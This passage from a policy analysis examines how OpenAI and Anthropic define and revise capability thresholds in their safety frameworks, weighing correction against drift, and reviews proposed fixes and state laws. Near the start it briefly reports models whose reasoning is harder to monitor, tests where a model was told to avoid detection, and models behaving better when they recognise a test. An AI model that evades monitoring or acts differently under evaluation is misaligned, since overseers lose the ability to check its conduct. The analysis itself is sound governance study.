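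These results are good evidence that Astra is better protected than Sol, but weaker evidence that the risk is low enough, because Astra can also do more damage if a safeguard fails. OpenAI's framework calls for an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, a kind of cut score for protection, but OpenAI did not state in its announcement what refusal rate it required. If it required 90%, Astra passed narrowly. If it chose the figure after seeing the result, the test did not constrain the decision. Finding no attempts in testing also does not rule them out in deployment. Zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

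OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, which counts against the company's own case. Most of this evidence came from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, and the company stresses that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security rules. That is a reasonable argument, but it means the decision depends more on the model's good behaviour, and less on the ability to catch bad behaviour, than it would have for Sol.

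The hardest judgement in the Astra case was about the safeguards. By September OpenAI was willing to apply the word "Critical", and the model's release depended on the meaning of "sufficiently", which is at least as vague as "Critical".

### Has OpenAI replaced the framework?

OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by late November. Its 18 November post describes safety cases and stage reviews, which are procedures, and introduces no new thresholds. In May, before the Astra decision, the company had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements. OpenAI said then that the Preparedness Framework remained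 the foundation.

OpenAI still uses the old terms. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has headings for a "Preparedness Assessment" and for tests of Critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI therefore continued to classify new models under a document it had called insufficient three months earlier.

### How the cost of a consequence affects the term

The consequences of crossing a threshold may influence what the threshold term means. A burdensome consequence might narrow the term, because a developer that would have to halt has a reason to demand more proof before applying it. The term might widen if safeguards already exist, because applying it would then add little burden.

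A developer can have good reasons to start applying safeguards to more models. Suppose that building safeguards and delaying a release would be a twentieth as bad as missing a dangerous model. The developer should then build them if the chance of danger is above about 5%. Once the safeguards exist, using them on another model might be only a two-hundredth as bad as missing a dangerous one, which lowers the sensible limit to about 0.5%. A model with a 2% chance of being dangerous would get full safeguards only in the second case. This changes the developer's policy, but it changes the meaning of "High" only if the developer also starts calling such models High.

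Both precautionary decisions in 2025 fit the widening hypothesis, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had safeguards ready. OpenAI's framework also notes that most releases may need few new safeguards, because the company can reuse old ones. In the GPT-6.2 system card, the biology tests have headings for both High and Critical capabilities, but the cybersecurity tests have one only for Critical. OpenAI may now assume that its models reach High in cybersecurity. The timing of the Astra finding also fits the hypothesis, because it came after OpenAI had built the safeguards and restarted its largest training run.

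But the models were also improving quickly, so more of them would have crossed the thresholds anyway, and expert assessments of a browser and an operating system take weeks. Separating these explanations would require a case in which a developer left one model unlabelled and later labelled a weaker model High, after the weaker model's safeguards were ready. None of the four decisions provides such a case.

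The simple form of the narrowing hypothesis fits the evidence less well. Critical carried the heaviest consequence in OpenAI's framework, yet OpenAI applied it on evidence that only partly covers the wording. The 2023 text fits the hypothesis better, because it combined strict limits on development with a definition that hardly any model could meet. When OpenAI made the definition easier to meet in 2025, it also replaced the requirement to reach Medium before release with a more flexible one. Both edits appeared in the same document, so nobody outside the company can say whether one made the other acceptable. Still, the two edits suggest that a developer under pressure can keep a term and make its consequence less restrictive instead of narrowing the term.

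OpenAI's framework explicitly allows the company to lower its own requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The same label would then require less protection. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Even with these limits, the least careful company would set the level that others have to exceed.

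OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause for Astra, since neither of its September announcements mentions lowering a requirement. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, the framework also directs it to consider the risk that other companies' models already create. The rule about a public announcement does not clearly apply to that judgement, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's release and report only that it had found them sufficient.

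## Revising a threshold and telling correction from drift

Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them since February 2026. OpenAI has replaced its framework once and is rewriting it again. Some of these revisions change which models a threshold covers. A reader can't tell from the texts alone whether such a change is a correction or drift, and also has to look at the models, the timing and the reasons for the change.

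### How to judge a revision

The first step is to compare the old and new wording one part at a time: actor, baseline, task, degree of help, harm and consequence. A developer may loosen one part and tighten another in the same edit, and someone who reads only the new text will miss this.

The next step is to list the models that the revision moves across the threshold, or invented cases if no real model is close to it. Researchers did the same when the definition of high blood pressure changed, counting the people who gained a diagnosis. An edit that only clarifies should settle cases that the old wording left open. An edit that moves a case the old wording plainly covered changes the threshold, even if the developer calls it a clarification.

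Next, a reader can check the developer's stated reason for the edit, ideally in more than one place, because an announcement and a changelog can describe the same edit differently.

Another sign of drift is that a model near the threshold was awaiting a decision when the threshold was revised. This evidence is not strong, because developers also learn most about a threshold when a model gets close to it. Suppose 30% of revisions are drift, and a model is near the threshold in 80% of those cases but in only 40% of corrections. Learning that a model was near the threshold then raises the chance of drift from 30% to 46%.

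The final question is whether the reason for the revision concerns the harm. It does when the water utilities explain that their staff can run the pumps by hand. If testers can't tell whether a model has reached the threshold, the problem is measurement. The developer can then justify adopting a new threshold that is easier to measure and covers the same danger, as physicists did with temperature, but not one that covers less. Cost or competition may be a good reason for the company, or even the world, to change the threshold, but it doesn't make the change a correction.

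The most useful evidence would be a statement from the developer of how the waiting model would have come out under the old wording.

### Anthropic's autonomy tasks

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model that succeeded at half of a list of tasks related to autonomous replication would need stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the checkpoint as the ability to do "a wide range of advanced software engineering tasks" that would take an expert two to eight hours.

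The consequence changed along with the task. Reaching the old threshold triggered the safeguards of ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Reaching the checkpoint triggers more testing and a public update, and Anthropic will "aim" to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so.

Anthropic had changed the tests before it changed the policy. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its latest round of testing, although one could read the policy as requiring an update first. At least one model's result was therefore based on the new tasks. The review gives no scores on either set of tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether the swap changed the result.

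An obvious criticism is that Anthropic weakened the "if" in its if-then commitment, and other edits from the same month support it. Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety margin and the rule about counting abilities that could be brought out for less than 1% of the cost of training. It also lengthened the maximum gap between full assessments from three months to six. Suspicion is to be expected because, according to the review, the company had recently missed some of these requirements. Its last tests were three days late, and one set was not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step.

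Anthropic replied that the new tasks were a better test of the two-to-eight-hour level that the old ones were meant to represent. It had originally picked replication to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and it now believed that these abilities, at the level first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. It also introduced a threshold for AI research, which it considered a more serious danger. And it took on the burden of arguing that each model was sufficiently far from every threshold, instead of only running a fixed list of tests.

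Replacing the placeholder tasks was probably a correction, since Anthropic had called them placeholders and the new ones seem to fit the description better. Turning the threshold into a checkpoint was probably also a correction, because the stated reason concerns the harm, but we can be only moderately confident of this because Anthropic published its conclusion about the danger without the analysis behind it. Removing the safety margin looks more like drift. Anthropic replaced it with "informal estimates" of how much better a model might get, explaining that the science of testing could not support a precise margin. That reason concerns measurement rather than harm, and uncertainty about how large a margin should be is hardly a reason to require less of one.

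### The "zone of ambiguity"

Explaining its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had passed it.

Anthropic gave biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the passes weren't a strong argument that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended.

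Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it took precautions on its own and could make only a weak case to others because it was uncertain itself.

The ambiguity seems real, since test results from mid-2025 showed models ahead of virologists on written questions but no clear benefit in the laboratory. However, ambiguity doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. Its 2025 policy already required precautions in doubtful cases, and this had worked for Claude Opus 4. Ambiguity only made the rule likely to apply sooner, at levels where the safeguards might not be achievable.

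Anthropic's other two reasons explain more. It said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a RAND report, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic considered defining the safeguards for higher levels so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. That would have been drift, because the labels and the promise to comply would have stayed the same while the protection disappeared. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. The company still promises to delay development in some situations, for example if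 it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought the policy was irrevocable. But Anthropic gave up the general commitment in version 3.0 without claiming that any developer had met the footnote's condition. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

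Outside opinion was divided. Williams and Freund thought that, on balance, being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow, but they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credited Anthropic with candour, but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on, which would make later agreements between companies and governments harder to reach. In a second post with the same title, thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and its main standard is a "strong argument" for safety.

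These assessments are compatible, since a company can be honest about breaking a promise. But thezvi's point matters more for what the thresholds mean. Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, and it may be right, but it had not learned that models at the threshold were less dangerous than it had thought. Changing what happens when a model reaches the threshold was therefore a policy choice, made openly and perhaps defensible, rather than a correction.

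### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

In 2025 Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. The higher one concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and Anthropic has reworded it three times since:

| In force from | What counts as dramatic acceleration | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
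| 2025 (version 2.2) | An observed or projected gain in one year equal to two average years | The average pace from 2018 to early 2024 |
| 24 February 2026 (3.0) | A model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | The same period |
| 2 April 2026 (3.1) | Anthropic will "observe or expect" double the rate of progress, plausibly because of automation | The pace expected without significant help from AI |
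| 8 July 2026 (3.4) | The same | That pace, and also the fastest extended pace observed without such help |

Alongside the 2025 version, Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computation used in training grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, better methods contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements after training a further factor of 3. Multiplied together, these make about 35 times a year, so two years' progress in one year would be 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to roughly 1,000 times.

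Version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold at a suspicious moment, two weeks after Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it. Anthropic admitted then that ruling it out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". That reason for dropping the threshold concerns measurement, and the next model might well have crossed it. But the danger behind the threshold was mainly that a misaligned model would do harm from inside the company, and Anthropic kept a response to that danger. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and Version 3.0 has a separate threshold for models that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. Some models will reach that threshold sooner, because it doesn't require a model to replace a researcher. The change therefore looks like an acceptable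 replacement, though not a clear correction.

The April edit began as a clarification. Readers had noticed that "compress two years" of progress could mean doubling the speed of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. These differ because twice the work doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies the speed of progress. Anthropic said on its website that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy, although the document's own changelog mentions "some substantive changes".

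The changelog is closer to the truth, because the baseline moved. Suppose progress averaged 10 points a year on some index from 2018 to 2024, and that the fastest extended pace without much help from AI was 12. Three invented years would then come out as follows, if the other conditions are met:

| Invented year | Pace without AI's help | Actual pace | 2025 wording | April 2026 wording | July 2026 wording |
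|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 6 | 13 | Not reached (needs 20) | Reached (needs 12) | Not reached (needs 24) |
| Much more money and some help from AI | 14 | 22 | Reached (needs 20) | Not reached (needs 28) | Not reached (needs 28) |
| AI doubles a record pace | 12 | 25 | Reached (needs 20) | Reached (needs 24) | Reached (needs 24) |

The April wording narrowed the definition of dramatic acceleration in one way and widened it in another. It stopped counting acceleration that came from a bigger budget, which makes sense for a threshold about automation, and began counting years in which AI masked a slowdown. The July wording only narrowed the definition, by adding a second comparison and requiring that the trend "seems likely to" lead to even greater acceleration, where the April text had "could".

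Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the July edit by the first case in the table. If progress is steady only because AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, one might expect it to stay steady, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. This reason concerns the harm, but it overlooks that a company that gets half its progress from AI may already be losing track of how its models are built, even if the total pace is ordinary. Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing that it "may lose visibility" into parts of its work as it relies more on Claude.

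The timing also calls for caution, because the result was so close that a small change in wording could decide whether the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated from the figures in the private version that it was 1.97, and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

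Under the narrower wording, Anthropic avoided the label only briefly. In a filing on 2 November, it said that it might soon reach the threshold but that no current model had. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, adds that the company was considering another policy update to preserve human control over the development of its models. Eight days after the filing, Anthropic made its declaration based on future models.

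That declaration would have been hard to make under the February wording, which referred to what "a model" could do. The word "expect" in the April text allowed it, as "projected" had in 2025. The edit that mattered most in November therefore made the threshold easier to reach, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic kept revising the threshold to stay below it.

Under the 2025 policy, a model that reached the higher threshold would have required, at least, security against theft by states. Version 3.4 recommends roughly that level of security for the industry, while Anthropic's own plan is to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför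 börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish report based on the Financial Times, described the company as having activated part of its framework. A reader who remembered the old policy might take that to mean the company had paused.

Anthropic did slow down somewhat. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that on 30 November chief executive Dario Amodei announced a 14-day wait before the company uses any new frontier model to improve later ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But version 3.4 does not include waiting periods in its plans for this threshold, and Amodei called the delay proactive. The company could shorten or drop either measure without revising the policy.

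The April edit to the wording was mostly a correction, though it had a larger effect than Anthropic first admitted. The July edit was probably a correction too, but this is less certain because it only narrowed the threshold and came when a close result was due. Calculating the August figure under both wordings would help settle this. The weaker consequence dates from February, and the verdict on the dropped commitment also applies to it.

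### Novel chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which it calls CB-2, changed twice in just over a year:

| | 2025 (version 2.2) | 24 February 2026 (3.0) | 26 May 2026 (3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A "well-resourced team" |
| Degree of help | "Substantially uplift" | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier |
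| Harm | None stated | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The 2025 version had a different name and covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well. It also explained that a model would meet the threshold if it let a team with the skills of new PhD biologists come close to matching a world-class state weapons programme.

The May 2026 edit made the threshold easier to reach in one way and harder in another. A weapon as bad as COVID-19 now counts, whereas before it had to be far worse. But significant help is no longer enough if the team still needs the specialist.

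On 9 June, two weeks after the edit, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company found that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it did not cross CB-2.

The finding does not contradict the new wording, since a model can help a great deal without replacing the rarest experts. But it closely matches the wording used two weeks earlier. "Significantly uplift" is hard to tell apart from "significantly help", and a well-resourced team seems at least as capable as a moderately resourced one. Mythos 5 could then have stayed below the old threshold only if the weapons it helped with fell short of the harm clause, which required them to be far worse than COVID-19. That is quite possible, because the clause was hard to meet.

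Anthropic's changelog gives the reason for the edit as "to better track the threat model of concern". This refers to the harm but does not explain what the company had learned about it. The reasoning may have been that if new weapons are rare because very few people can design them, a model that replaces those people changes the danger more than a model that speeds up everybody else. But a team that already has one such specialist would benefit from a model that speeds up its work, and the new wording gives that little weight.

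The company had limited reason to avoid the label, because crossing CB-2 mainly means extending existing protections. In 2025 it had expected the equivalent threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it never defined. A finding that a model can help build new weapons would still attract unwelcome attention at a launch.

Of the revisions here, this one is the most likely to have changed whether a real model met the threshold. The evidence doesn't establish that it did, and Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change that it explained badly or thought too sensitive to publish. Drift is perhaps about as likely as correction. Anthropic could settle much of the doubt by stating whether Mythos 5 would have met the April wording and, if not, which part it would have failed.

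### OpenAI's biology thresholds and persuasion

OpenAI rewrote its biological thresholds once, in April 2025, and changed several parts of them. In the 2023 framework, a model was rated High if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that enabled someone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat, or if it enabled an expert to develop a new one. It was rated Critical if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, enabled anyone to create a known threat, or could carry out the whole production process without a human.

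OpenAI's 2025 text keeps the reference to people with basic training, now called "novices", and adds a fixed 2021 baseline. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI could have argued that help last year's chatbots already gave was no improvement on existing resources. That help now counts. The fixed baseline is a good correction because it stops small increases from adding up unnoticed.

Other cases moved down. A model that helps an expert develop a new but only moderately dangerous agent was High in 2023 and now meets neither level. A model that enables completely untrained people to make a known weapon was Critical and is now High. The second change matters more, because only Critical can require OpenAI to halt development. A model that enables untrained people would also seem more dangerous than one that helps only people with some training, since it could help far more people. OpenAI also moved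 radiological and nuclear threats to a list of areas for further research, which have no formal thresholds.

OpenAI presented the revision as a sharper focus on abilities that could cause severe harm. That could explain leaving out moderately dangerous new agents, but not why enabling anyone at all to obtain a weapon should no longer count as Critical.

OpenAI's models were certainly close to the High threshold. Earlier in 2025 OpenAI had warned that they were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and it released o3 the day after it published the new framework, having found the model below High. But the edit does not seem to have made it easier for o3 to stay below that threshold, because the most relevant part of the definition was about novices, and the new baseline made that part stricter. Three months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High. The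 narrowing of Critical remains unexplained and may turn out to be drift once a model is capable enough to test it. So far it is hard to name a model whose classification changed because of the revision.

OpenAI removed persuasion as a category in April 2025, and after that no level of persuasiveness could block a release under the framework. In 2023 persuasion had been one of the four areas OpenAI rated, on a scale that ran from the persuasiveness of ordinary human writing to content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI had rated several models Medium, one level below the rating that would have blocked their release.

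OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not meet its criteria for a tracked category, which require, among other things, that the harm be severe and either sudden or irreversible. It planned to address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. This reason does concern the harm, because propaganda usually works slowly and a society can notice it and respond, which is not true of a released virus.

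But OpenAI introduced those criteria in the same document that removed the category, so the argument depends on whether the criteria are sound. Requiring harm to be sudden or irreversible will exclude slow harms, however large, and an election decided by manipulation may be hard to undo. The replacement measures also begin mostly after release, while the old threshold applied before it. Because OpenAI gave an argument for removing persuasion, the change was not drift. Whether it was a correction depends on whether slow harms belong in a framework for severe ones, and OpenAI could not have settled that with its tests.

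## Who else can fix the meaning: outside evaluators, published versions and law

Outsiders can't tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons under the wording it dropped two weeks before its finding. They could judge this more easily if Anthropic had published *anchor cases* with the earlier wording. An anchor case is a described model or scenario that a developer places above or below the threshold in advance. For example, Anthropic could have written that a model crosses the threshold if it saves an expert team a year of work on an agent far worse than COVID-19, even if the team still needs a rare specialist at the end. The May edit would have moved that case below the threshold, and Anthropic would have had to explain why.

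### Ways to hold a term steady

Anchor cases are best for detecting changes in wording, because readers can check whether an edit changes how any case is classified. They can also reveal a moving baseline if each case describes what people can already do without the model. To reveal a weaker consequence, a case has to include the developer's response, as OpenAI's 2023 example of a model six months from Critical did. Writing the cases mainly takes experts' time. A detailed case about a weapon could also help an attacker, so the developer might have to give some cases to an outside reviewer instead of publishing them. Using real models as anchors takes less time. OpenAI has placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical in cybersecurity and Astra above it, but those placements don't show how to classify a model that falls between the two.

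Anchor cases do little to stop a developer from choosing a convenient test. Medical researchers address this problem by registering their main outcome before a trial starts, and a developer could register its tests, cut scores and elicitation effort before a model finishes training. Suppose five tests are equally defensible, and a dangerous model has a 30% chance of getting a reassuring score on each. If the results are independent, a developer that runs all five and then picks one has an 83% chance of finding a reassuring score, compared with 30% if it had registered a single test.

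Anthropic's 2025 policy applied this idea to safeguards. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the policy required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system with ASL-3 protections was operating within the accepted risk.

Publishing the test questions would let them leak into training data, so the developer would have to file them privately with someone it can't overrule. If a registered plan turned out to be wrong, the developer could depart from it, as Hong and colleagues did when they lowered one target, but it would have to date the change and make it before knowing the result. The developer could still register a harder test for its next model.

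Rerunning old models on a new test would reveal whether the threshold's meaning has changed. Suppose an old test of 20 tasks has a cut score of 16, and model A scored exactly 16. The developer writes a new test with a cut score of 12, and model B scores 11. Model B seems to be below the threshold, but model A scores only 9 on the new test. Model B therefore did better than a model that used to count as dangerous, and the developer has to lower the new cut score or explain why model A should never have counted. A gap of two tasks could easily be luck, so a real comparison needs a longer test. Reruns also require the developer to keep old models available and put as much effort into eliciting their abilities as it does for new ones.

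Once models score near the maximum on a test, running it on new models reveals little. To detect a change in the baseline, researchers also have to rerun the control group, as in the water utility example. That requires another trial with people, which costs far more than retesting a model.

Developers could also add warning levels below the threshold. Nobody is allowed to test the whole route to a biological weapon, so a committee can always justify "not reached" by pointing to one step the model hasn't been shown to help with. A warning level could depend on a measurable trial result, such as whether novices with the model finish a harmless laboratory task in half the time, or how often an expert has to correct the model. Reaching it would trigger a modest response, perhaps wider testing or tighter access. The developer would then have to act before settling whether the model had reached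 the threshold itself, so it would gain less by continuing to ask for stronger proof.

A developer can still change a threshold after setting a warning level below it, and can change the warning level too. A warning level can also weaken the consequence if it replaces a threshold instead of supplementing it, as Anthropic's autonomy checkpoint did.

A more drastic option is to let an outsider decide whether a model has reached a threshold. An evaluator with no product to launch has less reason to demand more proof or accept an easier test, and could apply last year's wording as well as this year's. METR came close to this role when it calculated Anthropic's research acceleration from private figures, but Anthropic still made the decision.

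It is hard to make outside evaluators independent of AI developers. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, which California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan sees as a possible conflict of interest. An evaluator who hopes for another contract may be lenient. The company may also control what the evaluator can publish. None of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A regulator could assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, but they would still need access to secret models and hazardous results.

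Outsiders have to interpret the same vague words. Two psychologists disagreed widely about Daryl Atkins's intelligence, and two evaluators could disagree just as honestly about whether a model's help is "meaningful". Moving the decision outside the company removes much of the bias, but the wording stays almost as vague, so outside determinations would work best with anchor cases.

Finally, a definition could have a sunset date, after which the developer must renew it with reasons or replace it. This is most useful for baselines, because a baseline can become outdated without anyone editing the text or changing a test. If OpenAI's 2021 baseline had a renewal date, for example, the company would have to say whether it still wants to count every improvement since then. But a developer could also use the renewal to weaken a definition, and the date might fall in the week of a launch. If the old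 definition lapsed without a replacement, there would be no threshold. It would be safer to keep the old text in force until a new one replaces it, and to choose the renewal date without regard to product releases.

### How much harm the law has in mind

A developer can abandon these measures when they become inconvenient, unless the law requires them. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing "catastrophic risk". Most of its duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.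 Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework.

| | People killed or hurt | Financial damage | What else the definition requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | A single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control |
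| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU, Code of Practice | No fixed number | No fixed number | A "systemic risk", which the AI Act describes as significant effects on health, safety, rights or society that can spread at scale |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI separately decides which capabilities to track |

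A model that might help someone kill 500 people could pose a catastrophic risk under California law without meeting OpenAI's description of severe harm. If "thousands" of people means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's figure for people is at least 40 times California's, and its figure for money is at least 200 times as high. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, read the plurals less literally and paraphrase the definition as more than 1,000 deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

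The difference doesn't make OpenAI's thresholds unlawful. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but not "High" or "Critical". It requires developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose such a risk, but lets them choose those thresholds.

SB 53 also sets a baseline by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model such as GPT-4). A developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. But if someone posts the chatbot's answer on a website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, so the baseline could still move.

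In other respects, the definition is narrower than companies' thresholds. The cyberattack must be the model's own conduct, with no meaningful human oversight. A model that made skilled hackers far more destructive while they directed every step would apparently not pose a catastrophic risk under the law. OpenAI's High threshold could cover such a model, because that threshold concerns removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. For weapons, the law requires "expert-level assistance", and it is unclear whether simple advice that enables a novice to succeed would qualify.

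Legislators changed these numbers too. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the threshold as 100 people instead of 50. New York's original bill also set it at 100, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill, she complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the later amendments addressed her concerns by aligning the law with California's. Consistency between states is a good reason for an edit, since companies can follow one set of definitions. But consistency is not evidence that incidents with 60 victims are more dangerous than previously thought, so lowering the threshold would count as drift towards strictness if the old definition had ever been in force.

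### Publishing, following and auditing a framework

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow its framework, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and hazardous details, but must say what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

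These duties make changes in wording much easier to find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened commitments without a change log or a clear justification. A large developer in California can no longer lawfully do this if the change is material. But the law doesn't require the justification to concern the harm, so it would seem to be enough for a developer to state that its competitors have dropped the same safeguard. The 30 days also allow a developer to change a threshold, release a model under the new wording and explain the change a few weeks later.

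A change in a threshold's meaning is harder to see when its wording stays the same. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. A summary that names the tests and cut scores, rather than saying only that the model "remained below the threshold," would let readers compare one model's assessment with the next.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how California should put the law into practice. The report describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make, and says the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. (One of the report's writers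 has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

People disagree about whether anyone can check the claims yet. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of SB 53 mostly supports this objection. The state receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of assessments, and the law protects employees who raise concerns, but it doesn't assign any official to repeat a developer's tests.

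Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* mentions independence criteria that restrict financial ties, though the developer still hires the auditor.

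A compliance audit is different from an outside determination. Suppose a framework requires a deep dive when a model scores 16 out of 20. An auditor can look up the scores and check that the deep dives took place. If the framework instead leaves the decision to a committee's holistic judgement, the auditor can check that the committee met and read the reports, but can hardly call its conclusion a violation. An audit also can't show that a threshold is in the right place, because a developer can comply fully with a badly chosen one.

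California may eventually take some of these choices away from developers. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed one law on standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of AI auditors. On 18 November he released expert recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which it describes as a model designing its own successor without human input.

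That description differs from Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which requires an expected doubling of progress but doesn't require people to leave the process. Anthropic declared its threshold met eight days before the recommendations came out. A company can pass its own threshold while still far from the condition the state wants to limit, so legislators who write a cap will have to specify which of the two they mean.

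### Does liability encourage vague wording?

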